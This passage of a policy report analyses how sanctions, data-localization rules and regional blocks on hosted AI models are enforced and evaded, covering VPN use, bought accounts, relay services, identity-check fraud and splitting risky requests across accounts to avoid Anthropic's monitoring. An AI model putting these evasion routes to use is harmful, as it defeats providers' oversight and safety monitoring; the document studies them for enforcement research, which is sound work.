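Several companies had evidence that users were in sanctioned places but didn't use it. BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for shops, checked the shops but not their customers, even though it sometimes received the customers' names and postal addresses and, from November 2017, their IP addresses. OFAC (2021) found that buyers in sanctioned places had spent about $129,000 through BitPay. ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that reached a settlement in 2025 for 17,183 apparent violations, also had IP data indicating that users were in sanctioned places,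 according to DLA Piper (2026). An AI company that sells access through an API could make BitPay's mistake if it checks the business that holds the account but ignores information it receives about that business's users.

Other companies relied too much on checks at sign-up. Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, tried to stop people from opening accounts in sanctioned places but didn't block later transactions by IP address, so an existing customer could trade from Iran. At Interactive Brokers, more than 200 account holders made nearly 12,000 transactions from Iran, Cuba, Syria and Crimea. According to OFAC (2025), the vast majority had supplied identity information showing that they normally lived elsewhere. That information may well have been true, but the rule also depended on where they were when they traded. The broker had an IP block, but a software fault let some users through, and its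 list of blocked addresses omitted Crimea until May 2019 and the Crimean city of Sevastopol until June 2021.

The broker TradeStation had two layers of location checks, and both failed on its mobile app. Software introduced in 2018 caused one layer to read the address of TradeStation's own server in the United States instead of the customer's. In June 2021 an employee switched off the other layer to install an update and forgot to switch it back on. A subscription to daily alerts about blocked logins then lapsed, and for more than eight months nobody asked why the alerts had stopped. TradeStation had also built a tool that simulated logins from sanctioned places, but its internet providers blocked the test traffic before it reached the company's systems. OFAC (2026) calculated that customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made $4.4 million of trades in almost a year. TradeStation earned less than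 $2,000 from them.

None of those customers needed to do anything clever. A provider that counts its layers of protection without testing them could easily believe that a block works when it doesn't.

In the worst cases, staff helped customers evade the checks. Exodus makes software for storing cryptocurrency and using outside exchanges. K2 Integrity's *OFAC Exodus Settlement* explains that the company had no controls on its platform to back up its terms of use. When users in Iran asked for help, some employees who knew about the sanctions advised them to hide their location with a VPN, according to OFAC's release on the settlement (2025). US authorities found that senior managers at the exchange Binance knew it was matching trades between Americans and people in sanctioned countries. Binance staff also encouraged valuable American customers to disguise their location.

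Exodus paid about $12,000 per violation, and BitPay paid about $240. The conduct of Exodus's employees probably contributed to the difference, but OFAC also considers the value of the transactions, whether a company reported itself and what it can afford.

These cases can't be used to calculate a leakage rate. Interactive Brokers' violations made up less than 0.0001% of its total trading volume, but a leakage rate would compare them with the trading that people in sanctioned places would have done without sanctions. Investigators can also count customers with Iranian IP addresses much more easily than customers who hid their location with a good VPN. And OFAC announces few cases, only 14 in 2025 according to Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* (2026).

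### Failure or delay

Ukrainian military intelligence has listed roughly 5,800 foreign components found in Russian weapons, about 68% of them from US-based companies. People who think the controls on Russia have failed can cite this list, but it covers only components that arrived. It doesn't show how many Russia went without, because a drone that was never built for lack of a chip can't be recovered and examined. Some of the components may also have come from stocks. Russian purchases of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands, for instance, rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December of that year.

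The other view is that controls work by delaying goods, raising their prices and reducing the quantity that arrives. Lost revenue at Russian companies is strong evidence for this, because companies that had replaced everything cheaply would not have lost revenue. Falling import values may understate the effect. If a country spends half as much on a product and the price has risen by half, it receives a third of the former quantity. Evidence of lasting delay is weaker, because the first new routes took only two to four months to set up and no study has measured how much longer each order takes now.

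For the Russian economy as a whole, the second view fits the evidence better. For weapons components, the first seems more accurate, at least up to 2023, since Egorov and colleagues found no fall in imports. Even so, demand rose so much during the war that steady imports could hide a shortage, and higher prices left Russia less money for other things. Sanctions have had some success in raising Russia's costs, but they have not stopped it from getting parts for its missiles. Buyers of smuggled AI chips may likewise accept a high price if they need only a limited number.

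Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would need the quantities of particular part numbers delivered to known factories, with prices and the dates of order and delivery, rather than customs values. Manufacturing dates on recovered chips would help separate old stock from new supply. Researchers would also need to know how many weapons the factories had planned to build, how many they finished, and whether the shortfall came from missing parts or another cause, such as a lack of workers.

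## How data-localization rules are kept and evaded

Data-localization rules require companies to keep information about a country's people inside that country. Governments adopt them so that their own regulators and police can reach the data, or so that foreign ones can't. Most companies subject to these rules are large and well known, but outsiders have great difficulty telling whether they comply.

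### What the rules demand

The mildest data-localization rules require companies to keep a copy of the data in the country. A 2014 Russian law requires companies to store Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *New Russian Law Will Require Personal Data of Russian Citizens*, the law did not expressly forbid sending the data abroad afterwards, so a company could hope to keep a full duplicate abroad. Russia tightened the wording on 1 July 2025, and companies may no longer use a foreign database when they collect the data. The Russian law firm EPAM warned in *Localisation of Personal Data and Special Categories of Data Subjects* (2025) that officials might read this as an almost complete ban on foreign servers.

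India goes further for payments. Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store their data, including full transaction details, only in India, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the directive. The central bank later clarified that a company may process an Indian payment abroad if it deletes the foreign copy within a day. That deletion is hard to check because an inspector would have to search every server where the file might still be.

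Other rules restrict access from abroad, wherever the data is stored. Since April 2025, a US rule has limited how much people and companies tied to China, Russia and four other countries can access large collections of sensitive data about Americans. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't require personal data to stay in Europe, but it lets companies transfer data elsewhere only if the data remains about as well protected as it would be in Europe. A case against TikTok centered on whether an employee abroad "transfers" data just by viewing it.

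### Why companies do the evading

The companies that keep the data have the motive to evade localization rules, because complying means paying for extra servers, splitting databases that were designed as one, and limiting which engineers can repair them. Users evade streaming geoblocks because they want the film, but a cardholder in Delhi gains nothing from having her payment records in Virginia instead of Mumbai, and normally doesn't know where they are.

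Refusing outright to comply is risky for a company with offices and customers in the country, so partial compliance is more tempting. Suppose a messaging company moves its Russian customers' names and phone numbers to a data centre in Moscow and sends the regulator a copy of the lease. Its backups stay in Ireland, its error logs (which contain fragments of messages) go to California, and an engineer in Poland can open the Moscow database whenever it breaks. The company can truthfully say that it stores Russian data in Russia. Its managers may not know about the logs, since large computer systems copy data automatically for many purposes.

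### Russia: one block and many small fines

LinkedIn was the first major test of Russia's data-localization law. A Moscow court ordered the site blocked in August 2016, an appeal court upheld the order on 10 November, and a week later the regulator, Roskomnadzor, told telecommunications companies to block it. About six million users lost access. Talks between the company and the regulator failed in March 2017, according to Fortune's *LinkedIn Can’t Reach an Agreement With Russia* (2017), and the site stayed blocked.

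Russia's dispute with LinkedIn was more about documents than about any inspection of servers. A spokesman for the regulator, Roskomnadzor, said LinkedIn had failed to provide documents on moving its databases to Russia, according to ITPro's *Russia has officially banned LinkedIn*. LinkedIn's lawyer replied that the regulator had presented no evidence and that an Irish subsidiary, not the American company, handled the data of users outside the United States, according to TASS's *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn* (2016).

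Russia treated larger social networks more leniently. It fined Facebook and Twitter over data localization but did not block them until March 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and then for other reasons. It has also fined many other companies.

| Date | Fines for not localizing data, in roubles |
|---|---|
| February 2020 | Facebook and Twitter, 4 million each |
| July 2021 | Google, 3 million |
| August 2021 | Twitter, 17 million; Facebook, 15 million; WhatsApp, 4 million |
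| July 2022 | WhatsApp, 18 million; Apple and Tinder, 2 million each; Snapchat, 1 million |
| August 2026 | Google, 3.8 million; operator of the Chinese marketplace Poizon, 1 million |

The figures up to 2022 come from East-West Digital News' *Russia fines Tinder, Snapchat, WhatsApp for data storage law violations* (2022) and Global Voices' *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021). The latest come from РИА Новости's *Суд оштрафовал Google за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026) and ПРАЙМ's *Суд утвердил штраф оператору Poizon за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026). None of the fines was large enough to change a multinational's plans. Facebook's 15 million roubles came to about $200,000, slightly less than its average revenue per minute that year. Facebook and Twitter hadn't paid their 2020 fines, and commentators said the fines would be hard to collect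 because neither company had a legal entity in Russia.

Many companies said they had complied, and the authorities listed roughly 600 technology companies as following the law, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian court fines Apple for breaching data storage rules* (2022). But such a list is weak evidence of where the data was. Apple told the authorities in 2018 that it had moved its Russian data, and a court fined it four years later for not doing so. Microsoft passed an inspection in 2016, according to Elterman's *Why LinkedIn was banned in Russia*, but a court fined it 3.5 million roubles in August 2026. РИА Новости's *Microsoft оштрафовали за отказ локализовать данные российских пользователей* (2026) gives localization as the reason, though accounts of the legal grounds differ. An outsider can't tell whether these companies had moved only part of their data or later moved some of it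 out again, or whether the regulator had changed its standard or wanted to punish American companies during the war.

### India: a ban on new customers

India used a more effective penalty in July 2021, when the Reserve Bank of India (2021) barred Mastercard from adding new Indian customers to its network. The bank said that Mastercard had not complied with its data-localization rules despite "considerable time and adequate opportunities". Existing cardholders were unaffected. BQ Prime's *RBI lifts restrictions on Mastercard in India* reported that the ban also hurt banks that relied on Mastercard, particularly RBL Bank, which issued most of its credit cards on that network.

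The Reserve Bank of India (2022) lifted its ban on Mastercard issuing new cards on 16 June 2022, citing "satisfactory compliance". It lifted similar bans on Diners Club in November 2021 and American Express in August 2022. All three companies eventually satisfied the regulator, whereas Russia first fined Google in 2021 and was still fining it five years later. Mastercard lost business in a growing market every month it held out, and it couldn't treat that loss as a minor running cost. India also had a use for the data. It wanted "unfettered supervisory access", as quoted in The Wire's *RBI lifts curbs on Mastercard over issuing new cards* (2022), and a regulator that regularly asks for records will notice if they are missing.

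However, it won't detect an extra copy abroad. To check for one, the central bank relied on auditors' reports about the companies' systems. The public knows that the regulator was satisfied but can't check its judgment.

### Ireland: TikTok and access from China

The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises TikTok for the EU because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. In September 2021, the commission opened an inquiry into transfers of European users' data to China, where TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has many of its staff. TikTok said it stored the data in Singapore and the United States, and staff in China had only remote access to it.

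TikTok argued that storing the data outside China made a legal difference, because Chinese authorities could not lawfully demand it there. But when an employee in Beijing opens a record held in Singapore, a computer in Beijing processes it. The Data Protection Commission (2025) therefore treated remote access as a transfer. In April 2025 it decided that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that the data was as well protected as in the EU. In its own legal assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese security and intelligence laws that fell short of European standards. The regulator fined TikTok €530 million, including €45 million for not telling users about the transfers, and ordered it to stop them. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes this as the first such enforcement to concern remote access rather than storage.

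TikTok had also said incorrectly, for more than three years, that it did not store European data on servers in China. In February 2025 it discovered that some had been stored there, and in April it told the regulator, which had already sent a draft of its decision to other European authorities. The regulator had investigated for over three years without finding this data, and learned of it only because TikTok disclosed it. TikTok said that the amount was limited and that it had deleted the data. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited's transfers* (2025) describes a second inquiry, into the storage itself and whether TikTok had met its duty to cooperate.

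The regulator has struggled to stop the transfers, even after ruling against them. In *2025 IEHC 619* (2025), TikTok told the High Court that compliance would cost it billions of euros. The court suspended the order during the appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026, as RTÉ reported. In June the High Court upheld the findings against TikTok but told the regulator to reconsider its corrective orders, partly because the regulator hadn't explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures made no difference. According to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, TikTok could continue the transfers in the meantime, almost five years after the inquiry began.

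Fines also take a long time to collect. The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines of all kinds but had received barely €20 million by September 2026, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes anything.

The June judgment may matter more for future cases than the fine does. The court rejected TikTok's argument that a company only needs to satisfy itself that data is safe abroad. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains that the regulator doesn't have to study the foreign country's laws itself. It can rule against a company if it finds a gap in the company's own assessment. A regulator that can't see inside a company's systems can therefore still enforce the rules, though this works better against companies with poor documentation than against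 those that submit thorough but false documents.

### Measuring where data goes

Researchers can follow data on the first part of its route, from a user's device to a server. *Tracing Cross Border Web Tracking* (Iordanou, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2018) did this for the connections web pages open to advertising and tracking companies. For more than four months, a browser extension recorded these connections for 350 users. The researchers located the tracking servers, then looked for traffic to them in records covering more than 60 million customers of four large European internet providers.

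Most of the connections crossed a national border, but roughly 85% of those from the extension's users in the EU ended at a server inside the EU. That figure depended heavily on how Iordanou and colleagues located the servers. A commercial database listed many of them at their owners' American headquarters, which would have suggested that most of the traffic left Europe. The researchers instead used measured delays, which can prove that a machine is near a known point.

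*GDPR Compliance Assessment for Cross-Border Personal Data Transfers in Android Apps* (Guamán, Del Alamo and Caiza, 2021) compared where 100 apps sent personal data with the apps' privacy policies. It found that 66% of the disclosures about transfers outside Europe were ambiguous, inconsistent or missing. This figure measures poor disclosure, and some of the transfers may have been legal.

A single test can sometimes expose a problem. In *Move Fast and Roll Your Own Crypto* (2020), Marczak and Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, made a Zoom call between the United States and Canada and found that the encryption key came from a server apparently in Beijing. Zoom said it had mistakenly let Chinese data centres act as backups for calls from elsewhere. The researchers could see where the key came from only because the server sent it directly to their computers.

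All these methods can trace data only as far as the first server. If a tracking company receives a record in Frankfurt and then copies it to Virginia over its own encrypted lines, Iordanou and colleagues would count that record as having stayed in Europe. The 85% is therefore an upper limit on the share of tracking data that remained there.

### Checking a cloud provider

A business renting cloud storage usually chooses a region, such as Frankfurt, and the provider promises to keep the data there. The customer can test part of that promise by requesting randomly chosen pieces of a large file and timing the replies. If the correct pieces always reach a computer in Frankfurt quickly enough, there must be a copy nearby. Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011), in *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, proposed using such delays to check that a provider keeps copies in several data centres.

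But a second copy in Virginia would not affect the replies from Frankfurt. The test can therefore help enforce Russia's original rule, which required a copy at home, but not India's, which forbids copies anywhere else. To confirm that no other copy exists, the customer depends on the provider's contract, its access logs and reports by auditors whom the provider hires and lets into its buildings. These are useful because a provider caught lying to auditors could lose its largest customers. But auditors typically examine samples and written procedures, and may miss a forgotten backup, much as TikTok did.

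Encryption offers firmer protection if customers keep the key in their own country, because copies held abroad are then unreadable. This works for archived data, but most AI services have to decrypt a question to answer it.

### Storage at home, use from abroad

Proof of where data is stored does not show who uses it. In July 2025 the American news organization ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The systems were in the United States, so a check on the servers' location would have found nothing wrong. American "digital escorts" with security clearances typed in the engineers' commands, but some lacked the technical skill to judge what the commands would do. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work after the report.

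The same applies to AI, where a chip can stay in a Malaysian data centre while a developer in Shanghai rents it over the internet, and a model's parameters can stay in Virginia while people elsewhere use its answers. Compliance with a rule about location is easier to check than compliance with a rule about use, because an inspector can visit the server. To find out who used it, the inspector needs its login records and the customer's real identity, both of which the operator usually holds.

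Operators also have little incentive to look closely at their own records. TikTok's discovery of data in China contradicted evidence it had given in one inquiry and led to a second. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report, and the regulator would probably not have found the data. Regulators can reduce this problem by penalizing companies more heavily for failing to search than for problems they find and report promptly, or by giving outside inspectors direct access to the logs.

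## How people and companies in blocked countries reach hosted AI models

Would-be customers evade the restrictions on hosted models, while the company that runs the servers usually wants them to work. This differs from data localization, where the company that holds the data has the motive to evade the rule. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave mainland China off their lists of supported places, but many programmers there use their models through personal accounts they open or buy, paid relay services, or employers that have a subsidiary or a cloud contract abroad.

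### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrict

OpenAI and Google restrict access mainly by country. Both publish lists of the countries where they offer their chatbots and APIs, without explaining why any country is missing. American sanctions are the obvious reason for leaving out Iran and North Korea. The exclusion of China looks more like a business decision, since the workarounds Chinese companies use break neither US nor Chinese law, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal's summary of a Financial Times investigation. China's own rules are another obstacle, because AI services have to register there and pass a security assessment.

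Anthropic also excludes companies based on who owns them and people based on who employs them, citing national security. Its commercial terms require both customers and their users to follow the regional policy. Anthropic says it is the only frontier AI developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled firms, including those incorporated outside China. If that is right, the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai firm can be a legitimate customer of OpenAI or Google but not of Anthropic.

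Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required third-party services that connect users directly to its models to pass a review, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). OpenAI should learn more about legitimate intermediaries this way, but a reseller that already hides what it does is unlikely to apply for review.

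### How Anthropic tightened its restrictions

Claude has never been officially available in mainland China. Anthropic opened it to the public in July 2023, at first only in the United States and Britain, and later added other countries. By August 2024, members of a Chinese programming forum were sharing a template letter for appealing account bans, according to *Claude封号简史*.

Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025 and its identity checks in April 2026. Osawa, in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, wrote that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" until then because businesses, including large technology companies, were getting around its rules. Anthropic can also check companies, asking for the organization's legal name, address and registration number, and for a photo ID from the person who completes the process. Its list of required items doesn't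 include shareholder records, so a reviewer who wants to apply the ownership rule has to find those separately.

These checks did not keep new models out of China. People there began posting their impressions of Claude Fable 5 almost immediately after Anthropic released it in early June 2026. The restriction had more effect on a company that wanted to keep to its contract. That month, Anthropic's licensing terms led the American bank JPMorgan to remove Claude from the tools its Hong Kong staff can use (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*). JPMorgan isn't under Chinese control, but its staff were in an unsupported region.

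Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. This rate can't be applied to all bans, because people who appeal may have better cases than those who don't. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the user was entitled to an account, since some people who used the Chinese template got their accounts back. The 11.4 million bans include spammers and fraudsters as well as people in unsupported countries, with no breakdown by reason.

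In July, after the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies were using Claude, Anthropic stepped up its efforts against relay services and watched for signs of a user's location, such as the computer's time zone. Its hidden check in Claude Code had become public a few days earlier. In September, Leiphone reported a wave of Claude bans affecting the Chinese operations of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses.

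At the start of October, users in Russia and Hong Kong reported losing Claude accounts that they accessed through VPNs. Anthropic had not announced a policy change (Jin, 2026, *Anthropic массово блокирует аккаунты Claude за VPN*). The Russian business site RB.RU suggested that the company was enforcing its existing rule more strictly, which is probably right because neither place was supported before the bans.

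On 8 October, Anthropic announced an updated usage policy that would take effect on 12 November. Russian media reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies, but Meduza compared the May and November versions of the regional policy and found them identical. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also describes most of its changes as clarifications. Kommersant reported that Anthropic was tightening access to remove revenue from rule-breaking customers before its stock-market listing, but quoted no statement to that effect.

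The ownership rule is now worded more broadly than in the 2025 announcement, which gave majority ownership by companies as its example. The current rule also counts stakes held by individuals, but accounts differ on whether this means people who live in an unsupported region or people who come from one. A Singapore start-up that is 60% owned by a Chinese founder living there would be barred only if the rule goes by origin.

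In the days around 12 November, many users reported new requests for identification, some after a year or more of paid access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic had not yet released figures for identity checks or the resulting closures. It is therefore impossible to tell how much enforcement changed along with the publicity.

### Personal accounts

People in China can generally open and keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign means of payment, according to Wired's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026). Claude users who take the same precautions often report that Anthropic has suspended their accounts without warning. They therefore lose more subscriptions and have their work interrupted more often than ChatGPT users.

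Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studies this market, wrote in 2026 that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a VPN without triggering an identity check. One person's experience is weak evidence of how likely others are to succeed, but it does show that the checks were selective.

People with less technical skill often buy a ready-made account on a Chinese shopping site or on Telegram. Chongluadao (2026), a Vietnamese anti-scam organization, reports that sellers on Telegram offer paid Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. Buyers know that the account may soon stop working. They accept this for a short trial or occasional use, but a start-up whose programmers depend on the model all day needs more reliable access.

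Some features of Claude seem at odds with Anthropic's ban on users in China. Claude recently gained a Chinese-language interface, and its payment page now offers UnionPay, the Chinese card network, and lists China as a billing region. These features could be meant for the many people outside China who write in Chinese or keep a Chinese bank card. But if Anthropic accepts such cards, it can't treat every one as a sign of a barred user.

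### Relay services

Customers of a relay service need neither a VPN nor a foreign bank card, because the service forwards their requests from a server outside China and accepts yuan through an ordinary Chinese payment app. Legitimate aggregators also forward requests to many models, but they have contracts with the developers and charge standard prices.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the trade as a supply chain in which most participants handle only one or two steps and never meet the others. Qian published the study in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026 and based it on public listings, developers' online discussions and informal conversations.

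Suppliers of accounts are at the top of the chain. Some register accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. Others sell the foreign phone numbers and payment cards that an account needs, and a few specialists study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods change. Since April there has also been demand for people who can pass an identity check. Qian writes that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit them, but this claim rests on informal conversations and desk research. The black market around Worldcoin, a project that verifies people by scanning their irises, is a better-documented precedent. Scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold there for under $30.

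Relay operators run the software that forwards requests, take the payments, spread the traffic over a pool of accounts, and replace any that Anthropic closes. Community websites list the better-known relays and rank them by current price and reliability. Many smaller relays come and go.

The customers include individual programmers, university staff and students, companies, and developers who build the model into their own apps. Some are resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals. A student who buys Claude access on a shopping site may have two businesses between her and the relay's Anthropic account, and a third business may have opened that account.

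Resellers operate fairly openly. In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an ordinary office building in Haidian, Beijing's university and technology district, where six of the roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. That count comes from one occupant and covers one building, so it doesn't show how common resellers are in the district or the country.

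Relays that haven't registered with the Chinese authorities are illegal in China, but the government isn't especially motivated to stop developers from using American models, and small operators mostly go unpunished. Qian notes that the risk grows with the size of the business. This may make Anthropic's restrictions harder to enforce, because it encourages operators to stay small, and removing any one relay wouldn't disrupt a market of many small ones.

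### What a ban costs a relay operator

When Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the suppliers still have other accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours. A customer may notice only a failed request.

Bans still cost the operator money, and the amount depends mainly on how quickly they come. In an invented example, a $200 monthly subscription allows as much use as $2,000 would buy through the API, and an identity that passes Anthropic's checks costs another $30. If the account lasts the whole month, the operator pays $230 for $2,000 worth of use, or 11.5% of the official price. If Anthropic closes the account after a quarter of the month and refunds nothing, the operator pays $230 for $500 worth of use, or 46% of the official price. If the account lasts only three days, the operator pays $230 for about $200 worth of use,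 which is more than the official price.

In this example, the identity check only raises the operator's cost from 10% to 11.5%, while fast detection has a much larger effect. Relays were selling access at 70 to 90% below official prices in spring 2026, so either their accounts were lasting long enough to recover their cost or the operators had even cheaper ways of getting them. A sustained rise in relay prices would be better evidence that enforcement is working than a large number of closed accounts, because a relay can replace closed accounts and keep its customers.

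### Why the price can be a tenth of the official one

AI companies charge for API use by the token, a piece of text that is typically a short word or part of a longer one. Relays usually charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar, and the cheapest offers are 10% or even 5% of the official price. Relays can charge so little because their operators often don't pay the official price themselves. Sanctioned goods in Russia, by contrast, cost more than they do elsewhere, because someone bought them at the normal price and every intermediary added a margin.

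| Source of the discount | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free credits | Operators open many accounts to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API users | Developers' public discussions |
| Shared subscriptions | Several customers use one flat-rate subscription, which costs far less than the same use through the API | Developers' public discussions |
| Spare quotas and discounts | Operators buy other people's unused allowances or exploit company and university discounts | Developers' public discussions |
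| Fraud | Someone pays for the account with a stolen card | Qian considers the scale hard to verify |
| Cheaper models | The relay sends the request to a weaker model and labels the answer as the expensive one | Researchers measured this in an audit of relays |
| Sale of conversations | The operator records questions and answers and sells them | Developers' claims, with no confirmed sales |

Shared subscriptions probably explain a lot of the discount. A flat monthly price makes sense for Anthropic because most subscribers use much less than their limit. A relay that divides one subscription among several customers can use the whole allowance every day. This works with or without regional restrictions, so the low price would also attract some programmers in places that aren't blocked, such as Berlin.

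Passing off a cheap model as an expensive one is the best-documented item in the table. The customer may suspect it when answers to difficult questions get worse, but has no reliable way to prove it. It can also make the advertised discount misleading. If a customer pays 14% of the official price for Claude's strongest model but receives it only half the time, and the other answers are useless to her, she is effectively paying 28%.

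Relays can also make their customers use more tokens. When a programmer asks a series of questions about the same files, the provider normally keeps the material it has already processed and charges much less to use it again. Each time the relay moves the conversation to another account, the customer loses that discount and pays for the full text again. Relays switch accounts frequently to avoid bans, but some operators may do it deliberately to sell more tokens, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

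The claim that operators sell their customers' conversations is the most serious and the least supported. A relay can read everything that passes through it. In programming work this includes source code, the model's steps towards a solution and signs of whether the result worked, which would all be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers have said that operators offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from these records. Qian writes that nobody has verified whether operators do this systematically or who buys the data, although later in the same article she says the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets".

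Her more cautious statement fits the evidence better. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6 answers with no clear origin are available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but anyone with an ordinary account could have produced them. She also argues that operators can charge 5 to 10% only if they sell the records. This isn't certain either, because free credits and accounts opened with stolen cards cost almost nothing. Still, a company that sends its source code through a relay has to assume that a stranger may keep a copy.

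### Subsidiaries, cloud providers and expense claims

Large companies have more to lose from leaked code than students do, and they usually have offices abroad. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese companies were using Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure.

Ant, the financial company behind the payment app Alipay, gave employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through its internal network, according to people familiar with the matter cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. The network is connected to Ant's Singapore entity, so the requests could appear to come from a supported country. That entity has been ineligible to use Claude since September 2025 because its parent is Chinese.

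Five employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said that in 2026 the company began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, and that the engineers use them through VPNs. ByteDance reportedly denies facilitating access to Claude. Both accounts can be accurate if "facilitating" means supplying the accounts or the connection, but Anthropic would be unlikely to accept so narrow a meaning, since ByteDance is paying for the use.

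The two arrangements call for different checks. Anthropic could have identified Ant's Singapore entity from its name alone, so if it had a direct contract with that entity, someone failed to apply the rule. If a cloud company sold the access, Anthropic depended on that company's staff to ask who the customer was. A ByteDance engineer with a personal subscription looks like any other individual with a VPN. No search of company records would connect the account to ByteDance, and the expense claim that does connect them stays inside ByteDance.

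Anthropic responded to the report by repeating that it prohibits using Claude in unsupported regions or helping others to do so. It said it enforces this with detection systems that it keeps updating, and works with its partners to find and ban accounts that break the rules. Michael Aciman, a spokesperson, had told Wired a few weeks earlier that the company also works to disrupt the relay networks.

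If these workarounds break no law, the main penalty for a company like Ant is losing access, which is a much weaker deterrent than what a bank faces for handling sanctioned payments.

### Security and the loss of sight

Anthropic's case for the restriction is strongest for companies. It warns of forced data-sharing and distillation, and also that a firm controlled by an authoritarian government could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. By this reasoning, it makes sense to judge customers by who controls them, even if some harmless firms lose access.

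Excluding a Chinese student is harder to defend on these grounds. One reader, commenting on a ChinaTalk article, called it collective punishment to deny these tools to 1.4 billion people because of where they live or what their government does. A more practical objection comes from inside the industry. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that restrictions can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers, though it also condemns using fraud to get access.

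Anthropic could in principle admit individuals and exclude only companies. But a laboratory collecting answers for distillation can use thousands of accounts that look like they belong to individuals, and Anthropic says this has already happened. If Anthropic opened ordinary accounts to everyone in China, the laboratory would have far more genuine users to hide among. Whether the protection justifies excluding those users depends on how many of the accounts belong to laboratories, and on whether the laboratories would get the same data through relays anyway.

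Qian's main objection concerns safety more than fairness. When people move to relays, Anthropic sees the relay's account and address instead of theirs. If someone asks for help with a biological weapon, closing the account may inconvenience the relay for a few hours and leave the person who asked free to continue. A person could also divide a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over several accounts. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across many conversations, has exposed a network of accounts producing spam, but a carefully divided task would be much harder to spot. Qian offers this as a plausible danger and doesn't cite an actual case.

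If a relay really sends a request to Claude, the model still runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and it can refuse a dangerous question whoever is asking. She therefore goes too far when she writes that the relay operator, rather than the American company, controls how the model runs for these users. Anthropic does lose the ability to connect the question to a person and to that person's earlier questions. If the relay substitutes another model, Anthropic has no control over it, but then the customer isn't getting Claude.

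Lifting the restriction would make only some of these users visible to Anthropic again. A Chinese start-up that pays a relay because it can't get an account might well prefer to deal with Anthropic directly, for reliability and to keep its code secret. A student who pays a seventh of the official price has little reason to switch to paying full price, and someone planning a crime would presumably stay with the relay whatever the price. Losing sight of users is therefore a real drawback of the restriction, but mostly for customers who could afford the official price and have nothing to hide.

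## How much AI use gets past regional blocks

Nobody has counted the people in excluded countries who use a blocked AI model. Anthropic can't identify those who hide successfully, and relay services don't publish their sales. Companies and researchers have instead measured traces of circumvention, such as revenue from customers caught breaking the rules, the wording of scientific papers, and web addresses in published code. Several of these figures suggest that a lot of use gets past the blocks, but none of them measures the share that gets through.

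### Revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's rules

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the estimate appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public. A week later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reported the same range from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added third-quarter results.

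Revenue for the nine months was $33.242 billion, so these customers paid between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion. The revenue total fits other reports of $16.3 billion for the first half (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and $17 billion for the third quarter (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Companies can be liable for misleading investors in such a filing, so the estimate is probably a fair account of what Anthropic knew.

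The range covers every kind of breach, whether by a spammer in Ohio or a reseller in Beijing, and doesn't separate regional breaches from others. Anthropic didn't name the customers. Because the range describes customers rather than particular requests, it may also include legitimate work by a firm that broke a rule in only one of its offices.

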